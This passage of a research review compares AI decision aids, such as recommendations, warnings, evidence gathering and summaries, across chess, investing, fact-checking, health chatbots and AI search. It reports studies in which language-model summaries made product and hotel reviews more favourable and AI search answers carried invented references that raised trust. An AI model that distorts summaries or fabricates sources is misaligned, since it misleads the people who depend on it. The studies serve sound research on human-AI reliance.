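Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, moved the support to a different point in the decision process. Two members of the team had also worked on the study of pilots. The paper cites that study as showing that continuous support caused less overreliance than recommendations did, but the numbers of pilots are too small to support that claim.

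The 21 participants chose from 31 exchange-traded funds, each holding a basket of shares, for an imaginary client, a cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio for about ten years. They used two assistants built on a language model. *RecommendAI* proposed funds based on the current portfolio. With *ExtendAI*, participants first wrote down what they planned to buy or sell and why, and the assistant then added its comments to their text in bold.

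Suppose someone writes "I'll add a technology fund to balance my American fund." ExtendAI might insert a comment that the two funds hold many of the same companies. Inexperienced investors often overlook this kind of overlap and think their portfolios are more diversified than they are. RecommendAI might propose a healthcare fund without receiving the sentence that shows the mistake.

ExtendAI fitted better into participants' own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes. RecommendAI gave them more new ideas and took less mental effort. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred, and their preferences depended on their personality, expertise and way of making decisions.

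The advantage in outcomes is weak evidence. The study had only 21 participants, and no portfolio is objectively right, so "better" depends on the measure of success. Writing a plan also forces people to think before they see any advice, so participants might have done just as well by writing a rationale and receiving no comments. A comparison of two assistants cannot rule that out.

ExtendAI responds to a person's argument rather than gathering data. The trading platform displayed the information about the funds whichever assistant people used. ExtendAI withholds advice until the person has a plan, and its comments can then propose changes. The study provides some evidence that an assistant can help with a decision by finding gaps in the person's reasoning, without first proposing an answer.

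The new ideas from RecommendAI suggest a weakness in forward reasoning. An assistant that starts from what people have written is likely to stay close to options they already had in mind. Four of the pilots said that AI can help correct human errors, for instance by drawing attention to a good airport that a pilot doesn't know well. Even a poor recommendation can bring up an option worth adapting, as the physicians treating sepsis seem to have found. Withholding the answer makes most sense when people are likely to think of the good options themselves.

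### Chess players who see the move or only a warning

Chess software plays far better than people do, so chess experiments can separate the effect of withholding an answer from the effect of bad advice. In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to professionals and including 36 with master titles. The underlying 2025 working paper is *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, listed in *Stefanos Poulidis CV*.

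Participants played full games. In some, the software showed them the best move at certain critical moments (an *action signal*). In others, it marked the same kind of moment as important but didn't suggest a move (an *attention signal*). In the remaining games, players had no help.

Both the warning and the best move helped players choose better moves at the critical moments, and seeing the best move helped more. Over the next few moves, however, players who had seen the best move made more mistakes and took longer to decide, while those who had received only the warning played better. Over the whole experiment, players still did better with either signal than with no help.

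The warning alerts players to a position where careful thought will help, which they would otherwise have to discover themselves. It gathers no data either, since every piece is already visible on the board. Expert players got over 70% as much benefit from the warning as from the move itself. Less experienced players got less out of it, presumably because knowing that a good move exists helps little if they can't find it.

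The advice was right and players were right to take it, so this harm is not overreliance. The formula for crossover accuracy, as applied to the cockpit displays, leaves out such harm because it includes only the decision that the AI advised on. The chess results suggest that a recommendation that is always right could still do worse than a warning if enough unaided decisions follow, which the formula rules out.

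#### Why play got worse afterwards

Poulidis and colleagues think seeing the move interrupted players' thinking and made them put in less effort. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." A player who has not calculated has to catch up on the next move, which would explain both the slower play and the mistakes.

Advice may also fail to help because a chess engine's best move can lead to a position that a person does not know how to handle. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out that advice to play the best move assumes equally good moves afterwards, which people may fail to find. They propose taking the person's later decisions into account when choosing how to intervene.

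An invented position with two candidate moves illustrates the problem. The percentages are the chances of winning after each move, depending on who plays the rest of the game.

| | If the engine plays on | If the person plays on |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp attacking move | 90% | 50% |
| Quiet defensive move | 75% | 65% |

An ordinary engine recommends the attacking move, but this player would do better with the defensive one. The advice should therefore be the move that gives the player the best chance of winning, not the one that would be best if the engine played the rest of the game.

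The two explanations call for different remedies. If players are thinking less, the designer should withhold the move or make them work out the reason for it. If the position is too hard for them, the designer can still recommend a move but should pick one they can follow up. Researchers could help tell the two explanations apart by asking some players to work out why the suggested move is good before they play it. This would change how much those players think while keeping the position the same.

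### Skill after weeks of help

A longer study of chess-club members suggests that easy access to answers also affects how much people learn. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the 216 participants had at least a year of training, that about half were 18 or younger, and that they could use an online training programme at home for 12 weeks. According to the *Research platform overview*, everyone played against an engine set to their own level and received automatic alerts in critical positions. One group could also ask the software to reveal the move.

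Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that performance improved by 30% among chess players who could ask an AI for help and by 64% among those who could not. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, the players who could ask for help knew they were relying on the AI too much but used it more and more as the weeks went on.

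This study is better evidence about lasting effects than a few moves in a single game, and its participants used the software at home. It also suggests that letting people decide when to see the answer is a poor safeguard, even when they recognise the problem. But both groups received alerts, so the study does not show that alerts improve learning. The players had also joined a chess club and signed up for training, whereas an employee who will always have the software at hand may lose less by not learning, at least until the software fails or the employer expects them to catch its mistakes.

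### Lost speed against retained reasoning

The time people spend on the decision where they get help is a poor measure of the total time and effort involved. A warning makes a chess player stop and think, but players who are shown the best move take longer over their next moves. Pilots with continuous support did some of their thinking before the decision was timed. With ExtendAI, the extra work is easy to see because people have to write out their reasons every time.

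For accuracy, the trade-off has a simple form. Suppose a recommendation improves the current decision by *G* points more than a warning would, and makes each of the next *n* unaided decisions worse by an average of *L* points, again compared with a warning. If all these decisions matter equally, the recommendation is better overall if

*G* > *n* × *L*

With invented values of 10 points for *G* and 2 for *L*, the warning does as well as the alternative after five unaided decisions. The loss probably fades as the person gets back into the problem, so *n* should count only the decisions that the loss still affects.

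The chess article doesn't report how large the later loss was, so we can't say which signal is better by this test. If the 70% figure for experts covers whole games, the recommendation was still better overall. But if it covers only the critical moves, later mistakes could have cancelled the difference.

In some work, *n* is close to zero. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a pilot who has to change course at once to avoid a mid-air collision. The pilot has no time to reason, so a recommendation is clearly the right form of help. Their contrasting example is a loan officer who gets used to accepting correct recommendations and then has to judge an unusual application without one. The loan officer's later decisions may be the hard ones, so a small loss of skill could matter more than the time saved on routine cases.

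Continuing to reason for themselves should also help people notice when the AI is wrong, but these studies barely test that. The chess advice was almost always right. Only 16 of the 32 pilots saw recommendations, and each received only one that was poor.

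## When the gathered information is wrong: AI search, summaries and health chatbots

The main objection to using AI to gather data is that people who search or summarise with it see only what the system has selected, whereas chess players can see the whole board whether or not they get a warning. Search results and quotations misled fact-checkers less than verdicts did, but a system that never names an answer can still lead people to a wrong one by leaving out information or by the way it words the rest.

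### True passages that mislead

Suppose the approach roads in the bridge example had their own budget, so the claim that the bridge cost more than twice its budget is false. The search misses the auditor's report, which puts the cost of the bridge alone at 62 million, and shows the reviewer two passages:

- "The council approved 40 million for the new bridge."
- "The bridge and its approach roads have cost 83 million."

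Both passages are true. A reviewer who divides 83 by 40 gets 2.08 and marks the claim true. Opening the two sources would confirm both figures and probably make the reviewer more confident. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to think to look for a document that isn't on the screen.

The one clue in the passages is that only the second mentions the roads, so a careful reader may wonder what the bridge cost by itself. An AI summary could easily remove that clue by reducing the passages to "The council approved 40 million, and the final cost was 83 million." The reviewer could still find the detail about the roads in the newspaper article, but would have less reason to open it.

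| Error | Passages shown whole | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses a document | Possible, and opening the sources does not reveal it | Possible, and opening the sources does not reveal it |
| A qualification is missing | Possible if it lies outside the passage; opening the source reveals it | Possible for any qualification; opening the source reveals it |
| The meaning or tone changes | Not possible within the passage if the copy is exact | Possible; comparing the summary with the source reveals it |

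Summaries are also easier to study than missing documents. Researchers can compare a summary with its source, but they can measure what a search missed only if they know what it should have found. Most of the evidence is therefore about how AI changes information it has already found.

### Product reviews that become more favourable

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, San Diego, tested how summaries of product reviews affect shoppers. Seventy people read either original reviews or summaries written by a language model. Participants chose the product 84% of the time after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading the original, and were willing to pay 4.5% more. Summaries can have this effect without recommending anything.

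UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the researchers picked examples with extreme changes in tone between review and summary. Alessa and colleagues told peer reviewers that these summaries had turned neutral or negative reviews into positive ones. The 84% therefore shows how people respond to a summary that is wrong in the product's favour. No group read an accurate summary, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of summaries in general.

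The percentages may not measure willingness to buy either. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, participants chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product, such as an electric kettle. If so, 52% is about what chance would produce, and 84% is a strong preference for the product over its competitor. The difference is significant (p < .001), although the test treats repeated choices by the same person as independent.

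#### How often this happens

UC San Diego reports that the models changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases. The published paper gives 26.4%, but this is an average over six models and covers news interviews as well as product reviews. For product reviews alone, the average is 22.4%, based on the rates for each model in the replies to peer reviewers and in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*

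Few of these changes were of the kind the researchers tested on people. In the earlier version's results for four of the models, only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative product review positive, and the most common change was from positive to neutral. If the other 96% had no effect on people's choices, a 31-point effect in about 4% of cases would raise the average by only 1.3 points.

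Some of the measured changes may come from labelling errors. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. In a check on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it made independent errors at the same rate on reviews and summaries, the two labels would differ in about 15% of cases even if no summary had changed the tone. Its errors on a review and the matching summary are probably related, which would lower this figure. But three of the models in the earlier version had rates of only 14.5% to 16% on product reviews, so labelling errors could account for much of those rates.

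A change of label also doesn't always mean that the summary is distorted. One customer praised a tablet's apps, complained about its storage and battery, and returned it. The summary included all of this, but the label changed from neutral to negative. Negative seems a fair label for a review by someone who returned the product. One peer reviewer pointed out that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison, so we don't know whether people would preserve the tone better.

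Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* says that the AI "hallucinated 60% of the time" when asked about the products, but that figure comes from a separate test in which models judged whether news stories published after their training were true.

#### Which parts of a text the summary keeps

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether summaries favour the start of a text. This could matter for a review that opens with first impressions and ends with a fault that appeared a month later. They divided each text into thirds and used software to score how similar the summary was to each third. In 10.1% of cases, the score for the first third was more than 0.05 higher than the score for the middle third. Most scores were between 0.8 and 0.9.

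The rate was 4% to 8% for the four models in the earlier version and 13% to 24% for two newer ones. Asking a model to be unbiased and to cover every part of the text did not eliminate the tendency. In one model's summaries of product reviews, this instruction improved overall coverage but increased the share of summaries that favoured the beginning from 7.0% to 22.9%. The rate of tone changes stayed about the same, at 15.2% compared with 14.5%.

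### Hotel summaries on a travel site

In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared summaries that TripAdvisor had already published for 905 American hotels with 96,630 customer reviews. On a scale from –1 (negative) to +1 (positive), the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings and few reviews, where travellers most need an accurate account.

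This comparison probably exaggerates the distortion. Suppose 85 of a hotel's 100 reviews score +0.95 and the other 15 score –0.65. The average is 0.71, but a summary that accurately reports mostly praise and a few complaints about noise could score much higher. The scale also stops at 1, which leaves little room for a gap at hotels with excellent reviews, so we would expect larger gaps at poorly rated hotels anyway.

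The summaries also varied less than the reviews did, which may be the greater problem. Summaries that make every hotel sound equally pleasant give a traveller little help in choosing one, even if each summary is roughly accurate. Quan and Shen did not measure bookings, so their results do not show whether anyone chose a worse hotel.

### Links and confidence markings in AI search

A link to the source should help readers catch a misleading summary by letting them check the original. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether links also make people trust AI answers they have not checked. Their MIT experiment had a representative sample of 4,927 American adults and used nine searches on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation.

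The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and how willing they were to share it. Some participants saw answers without links to references, while others saw answers with links, some valid and some broken or invented.

Links increased trust and willingness to share, and invalid references increased them about as much as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree, and it varied by topic. Taken separately, only three of the nine searches showed a significant increase in both.

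Li and Aral conclude that the design of AI search can increase trust in inaccurate information. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they varied the references but not the accuracy of the answer. An answer with invented references may still have been true. The experiment does show that even invented references made people trust an answer more, and they would presumably have the same effect if the answer were false.

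Participants who saw AI answers with links clicked more and spent more time on the results than participants who saw AI answers without links. But this extra attention did not noticeably lower their trust in answers with invalid references. People who reported more trust spent less time on the results, although this correlation does not show which caused the other.

#### Marking uncertain sentences

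Another group saw coloured highlights on the text, orange where the model had low confidence and green where it had high confidence. Any highlighting reduced trust and willingness to share compared with an answer without highlights, and orange alone reduced them more than both colours together.

A useful display of this kind would make people doubt an answer's weak sentences without lowering their trust in the strong ones. Li and Aral measured trust in the whole answer, so their results do not show whether participants made that distinction.

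Highlights would not expose a poor selection of evidence either. In the bridge example, a model could correctly have full confidence in both the 40 million and the 83 million. Both sentences would be green, and no highlight would show that the 62 million was missing.

### Health chatbots and how the right answer gets lost

Li and Aral also ran 11,372 searches in each of seven countries, and 51% of the health searches returned AI answers. A chatbot lets people describe their own symptoms instead of typing a short search, which should help it find relevant information. It also creates a new source of error, because people may leave out an important detail.

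*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 participants in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios, such as a student's sudden and very severe headache. They decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

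Three groups each used a different language model. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was an internet search or their own knowledge. The chatbots could suggest conditions and give advice, so they did more than gather data.

When the researchers gave them the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in an average of 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

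The chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at identifying conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. One of the models, Command R+, searched the internet before answering, but its users did no better than the other chatbot users.

#### From the person to the model, and back

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions the models had mentioned. This makes it possible to separate problems during the conversation from problems in how people used the result.

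| Cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's side of the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points at the stage where the model had to mention a relevant condition, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the person's answer.

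**The first loss** came partly from incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the person added symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model, but in the other nine the model never received the rest. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

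The models also made mistakes, so the users were not solely responsible for the first loss. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem.

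The models' advice was mixed, so **the second loss** doesn't necessarily mean that people ignored good advice. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that people gave in their final answers, 38.7% were on the list. People therefore chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

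Someone without medical training who reads that a headache could be caused by migraine, tension or meningitis needs to know which symptoms distinguish them. The physicians treating sepsis had a similar difficulty with lists of treatments.

#### Would a better model solve the problem?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models would probably do better when given the full scenarios. But the models they tested already identified conditions with close to 95% success, so more medical knowledge could improve that result only a little. A model could reduce the first loss by asking better questions, as a doctor does, and the second by explaining which condition fits best and why. The trial does not show how well current models do these two things.

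Tests without real people would be a poor way to predict how well people do with a chatbot. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models acting as patients, these simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results for each scenario were unrelated to how well real people had done on it. Scores on medical exam questions also greatly overstated how well people would do. On some topics, the models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of their users succeeded.

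The participants were also acting out a written scenario. Real patients know their own symptoms better than someone who has only read about them, but they have no list of the relevant facts, and they may be frightened or in pain. The first loss could therefore be much larger or smaller in ordinary use.

### Summaries of evidence that people choose themselves

An assistant can let people select the evidence themselves and help only with organising it. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, February 2026) tested this approach in two experiments with 54 people each. Participants clicked to reveal one piece of information at a time, and could stop and choose between options A and B whenever they liked.

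The assistant, SERA, let people write short notes as they searched and used a language model to summarise them. A *gist* summary gave the main point of the evidence so far, while a *verbatim* summary kept the details of each option. After every summary, SERA asked people what mattered most to them or what they still needed to know. A third condition had no feedback.

Quan and Chin also varied how easy it was to know when to stop. In the easiest version, each new piece of information tended to add less than the last. In another, the value of new information fell and then rose to its highest point, so people could easily stop too soon. In the hardest version, the value followed no pattern.

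People made more accurate decisions and were more confident with SERA, especially when the value of further searching was harder to predict. Gist summaries helped people combine the evidence more efficiently. People who had them also seemed less likely to search for too long, although Quan and Chin describe this only as a pattern in the data. Verbatim summaries led people to explore more.

These results don't establish that the summaries were responsible. SERA's question about what was still missing may have helped as much, because it prompted people to think about gaps before they decided. The samples were also small, so the differences between gist and verbatim summaries need replication.

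SERA's users were better placed than people who read AI search summaries to notice when a summary changed the meaning of the information, because they had already seen everything that went into their notes. But they could still choose one-sided notes, and an accurate summary of those would be one-sided too. Asking what is missing could help, but only if the person can recognise the gap. The reviewer with 40 million and 83 million in their notes would still have to realise that they needed the cost of the bridge without the roads.

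## When each role does best: AI accuracy, difficulty and expertise

Gathered evidence can mislead people and so can a verdict, so the better form of support depends on how often the system is wrong and how many of its errors people catch. Suppose an AI is right with probability *p*. If *a* is people's accuracy when the AI is right and *r* is their recovery rate, then

overall accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 – *p*) × *r*

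### Calculating the crossover accuracy

Suppose that people do better with design 1 when the AI is right and better with design 2 when it is wrong. The two designs give equal accuracy when

*p* × *a*₁ + (1 – *p*) × *r*₁ = *p* × *a*₂ + (1 – *p*) × *r*₂

Rearranging gives *p* × (*a*₁ – *a*₂) = (1 – *p*) × (*r*₂ – *r*₁). Solving for *p* gives

crossover accuracy = (*r*₂ – *r*₁) / [(*a*₁ – *a*₂) + (*r*₂ – *r*₁)]

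This is the threshold *C* / (*B* + *C*) from the comparison of cockpit displays, written with the two rates that most experiments report. In the visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, *a* and *r* were 84.2% and 16.2% with a written explanation, and 75.8% and 37.5% with the AI's probabilities. The crossover is therefore at an AI accuracy of 21.3 / (8.4 + 21.3), or about 72%. The AI was right on only 60% of the puzzles, so people scored higher with the probabilities. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the rates stayed the same, people would score 77% with the explanation and 72% with the probabilities.

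| Design 1 and design 2 | Lead of design 1 when the AI is right | Lead of design 2 when the AI is wrong | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with reasons, quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 6.7 points | about 19 points | 74% |
| Verdict with reasons, passages (Si and colleagues) | 8 | 19 | 70% |
| Written explanation, probabilities (Cohen and colleagues) | 8.4 | 21.3 | 72% |
| Written explanation, prediction alone (lay people judging moles) | 4.8 | 6.5 | 58% |

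The first three results are surprisingly close, at 70% to 74%, even though they come from different tasks and compare different things. They also fall within the 65% to 90% range that the news-sorting experiment by Ma and colleagues suggested. But three small comparisons are not enough evidence to treat 70% to 74% as a constant of human behaviour.

In some comparisons, one form of support is better at any level of AI accuracy, given the observed success rates. On the law-school questions, students did better with AI-written explanations than with probabilities, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

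### How far to trust the result

The 72% crossover for the puzzles is only a rough estimate, because each group made just 80 decisions when the AI was wrong and 120 when it was right. If we treat those decisions as independent, the 95% interval for the gap in recovery runs from about 8 to 35 percentage points, and a gap of 8 points would put the crossover at 49%. The gap on correct answers could be zero, in which case showing probabilities would work better with any AI that makes mistakes.

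The formula assumes *a* and *r* stay fixed as *p* changes, which is unlikely. Operators in the life-support experiments checked less carefully when the aid had never failed, so the recovery rate may fall as an AI improves. The remaining errors may also be the hardest for people to spot.

If missing one of the AI's errors is *k* times as bad as spoiling one of its right answers, *r*₂ – *r*₁ must be multiplied by *k* in both places it appears. With *k* = 3, the puzzle crossover rises from 72% to 88%. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* raises a related objection to judging such systems by average performance, which can hide rare failures.

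For the data-gathering role, *p* may be the wrong quantity altogether. Suppose that a better language model reads the same passages that Si and colleagues gave their participants. Its verdicts improve, so *p* rises, and the formula predicts that people who see only the passages will improve as well. But they are reading exactly what they read before, so their accuracy should stay at 73%. If *A* is that fixed accuracy, the crossover becomes

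(*A* – *r*₁) / (*a*₁ – *r*₁)

This gives 73% for the experiment by Si and colleagues (the first formula gave 70%) and 69% for the DeepMind experiment (the first gave 74%). If the search improves instead, people who read the passages will become more accurate, but the AI's verdicts cannot be used to predict by how much.

### How low recovery can be

Two studies from 2026 measured what happens when a chatbot simply supplies an answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In an invented example, a kettle and a cup cost 22 pounds together, and the kettle costs 20 pounds more than the cup. Many people will say the cup costs two pounds, but it costs one.

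In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale each time. Those with access opened the chat on just over half the questions. When they did, they overrode wrong answers nearly three times as often as correct ones, but they still followed 79.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 92.7% of the correct ones.

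Across all questions, including those where people left the chat closed, accuracy was 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People without AI scored 45.8%. If those who left the chat closed did as well as people without AI, the recovery rate among those who opened it was only about 19%.

Shaw and Nave call adopting the AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Despite the negative name, the crossover formula implies that access to the chatbot improves accuracy once the AI is right more than 36% of the time. The effect on confidence is more worrying. People with the chatbot reported 77% confidence on average, compared with 65% for people without it, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. A second experiment added a 30-second limit, which lowered unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, but people followed wrong answers at about the same rate with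 and without the limit.

#### Giving up "I don't know"

Most experiments force people to answer, but those in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) let them decline. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

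Without AI, people declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in a replication. When they could ask the AI, they declined 6% and 3%. Without payment for accuracy, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The AI's answers therefore replaced correct answers as well as filling in for questions people would have declined. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the experiment that measured it.

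The paper attributes the change to merely having access to AI, but the effect probably comes mostly from reading its answers. In the experiments that counted requests, people asked for advice on about five of the six questions. The effect was just as strong in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically.

The accuracy formula counts "I don't know" as an error, so it understates the harm from AI. In one experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Those without AI were right on 27% of the questions and declined 41%, so they were wrong on about 32% and lost an average of half a cent per question. Those with AI were right on 16% and declined only 8%, so they were wrong on about 76% and lost an average of six cents per question.

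These experiments establish very little about ordinary use because the advice was deliberately wrong. When an AI is usually right, it would often be sensible to stop answering "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would do so as readily with such an AI.

### Why people and AI seldom beat the better of the two

Imagine someone who is right with probability *h* when working alone, and who follows the AI in a share *f* of cases without any sense of when it is right. Their accuracy is

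*f* × *p* + (1 – *f*) × *h*

This is an average of the AI's accuracy and their own, so it can never exceed the higher of the two. Relying more on the AI helps if *p* is greater than *h* and hurts if it is smaller. Complementarity requires people to follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and the difference has to be large. To beat the AI, they must correct more of its errors than they spoil of its right answers:

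(1 – *p*) × *r* > *p* × (1 – *a*)

If an AI is right 90% of the time and people keep 95% of its right answers, they have to correct more than 45% of its errors to be more accurate than the AI alone. People who see a recommendation often correct a smaller share than that.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone fits this account. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to TUN's *New MIT Study Uncovers When Human-AI Collaborations Outperform Solo Efforts*. People with AI often outperformed people alone, but not the AI alone. According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), combinations often did worse on decisions than whichever of the two was better alone, but looked more promising on creative tasks. The experiments predate most of the language models discussed here.

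When people are better than the AI at a task, combining the two usually helps, as the newsletter article *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox* also reports. Simple averaging would not explain this, so people who are better than the AI must also be fairly good at deciding when to follow it.

Difficulty matters when it changes the gap between *p* and *h*. A hard task favours a recommendation only if it is harder for people than for the AI. People were more accurate than the AI on the DeepMind sentences where it was least confident. On the visual puzzles, the AI was so much more accurate than unaided students that they would have done better by always following its answer.

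### What expertise changes

Experts usually have a higher *h*, so an AI has to be more accurate before its recommendations help them. The best overview comes from medicine. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies that each had at least 30 clinicians. AI improved performance about equally for experts and non-experts in nine studies, more for non-experts in six and more for experts in two. (The review gives the total as 16, although the counts add up to 17.)

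Experts accepted the AI's recommendations less often than non-experts in five of ten studies, and the other five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues conclude that expertise mainly affects how readily clinicians accept advice. Whether accepting advice less often benefits patients then depends on how accurate the clinician is compared with the AI, as in the averaging formula.

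Experts can also rely too little on AI. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. They gave its output too little weight, almost entirely because they acted as if it were less accurate than it was. Fact-checkers in another experiment also underused an AI tool, but mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was.

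The review does not settle whether explanations help. Of 13 studies that measured their effect on performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Three studies found that explanations made wrong advice more damaging. In one study, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain, which fits the idea that people need to know enough to check an explanation.

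Only one study in the review directly compared recommending with informing. Clinicians agreed with the AI more when it gave them instructions than when it presented the information neutrally. Greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, so this result is little evidence of which approach was better. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only three used large language models.

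### Agreement that adds no evidence

People can give an AI's answer too much weight even if they judge its accuracy correctly. One way this happens is *correlation neglect*, which means treating two sources as independent when they share information. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds on the claim about the bridge. On its own, a newspaper story would make "true" three times as likely as "false", and an engineer's statement that the roads had their own budget would make "false" five times as likely as "true". Together they give odds of 5 to 3 for "false", the right answer.

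The AI's answer, "true", is based only on the same newspaper story, so it adds no evidence and the odds should stay where they are. A reviewer who treats the answer as a second source and multiplies the odds by three again gets 9 to 5 for "true". In Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers who studied the problem at MIT, compares the effect to an echo chamber. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, gives the example of a doctor who adds a test result to an AI recommendation that already took it into account.

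Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when double-counting does harm. *Overlap*, written λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. *Trust*, written β, is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means no discount. If people ignore the overlap completely, a weak AI can make them less accurate than they would be alone when

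λ > 1 – β/2

With full trust, this requires the person to already have more than half of the AI's evidence, and with β at 0.5, more than three-quarters. Distrust therefore partly protects against double-counting, but it also makes people benefit less from a strong AI.

The model leaves little room for complementarity when overlap is high. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time alone, trusts the AI fully and already has 90% of its evidence. By the paper's thresholds, the two do better together than either does alone only if the AI's accuracy is between about 68% and 71%. Below that range the person should work alone, and above it the AI should decide. If the overlap is 50%, the pair does better than either alone as long as the AI's accuracy is no higher than about 75%.

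#### What the data show

Kong and colleagues applied the model to 315 people from an earlier experiment, ChatBench. The participants answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. People using GPT-4o scored 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, there was no significant difference between people using the AI and the AI alone.

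The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect. People gave the AI about 28% of the ideal weight. At that weight, the model predicts harm only if the overlap is above 86%. The study therefore explains well how double-counting could hurt decisions, but its participants' decisions suffered because they gave the AI too little weight.

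Some of the apparent distrust may have been a lack of information. The researchers measured the AI's reliability by running it up to 50 times on each question, but participants saw only one response, so they could not have known which questions the AI answered consistently well. A simulated rule that used this information raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. Kong and colleagues suggest that people could read the weaker model's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

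Another assumption in the model is that the format of the AI's output makes no difference. This seems doubtful for correlation neglect, because a reviewer can recognise a story they have already read if the AI quotes the newspaper, but not if it only answers "True". Gathered evidence may therefore protect people from double-counting, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### The cases side by side

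Unaided accuracy serves as the measure of difficulty in the table. "Untested" marks combinations that none of the listed experiments covered.

| Task | Forms of support | AI accuracy | Unaided accuracy | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) | Quotations; verdict with reasons | 60.5% | 67.3% | Crowd raters | 73.3% and 69.8%, not significant |
| Fact-checking (Si and colleagues) | Passages; verdict with reasons | 78% | 59% | Crowd workers | 73% and 74% |
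| Aircraft icing (Sarter and Schroeder) | Status display; command display | Varied | Not comparable | Pilots | Wrong commands did the most harm |
| News sorting (Ma and colleagues) | Option analysis; recommendation | 90% or 65% | About 80% | Lay people | Recommendation better at 90%, no clear difference at 65% |
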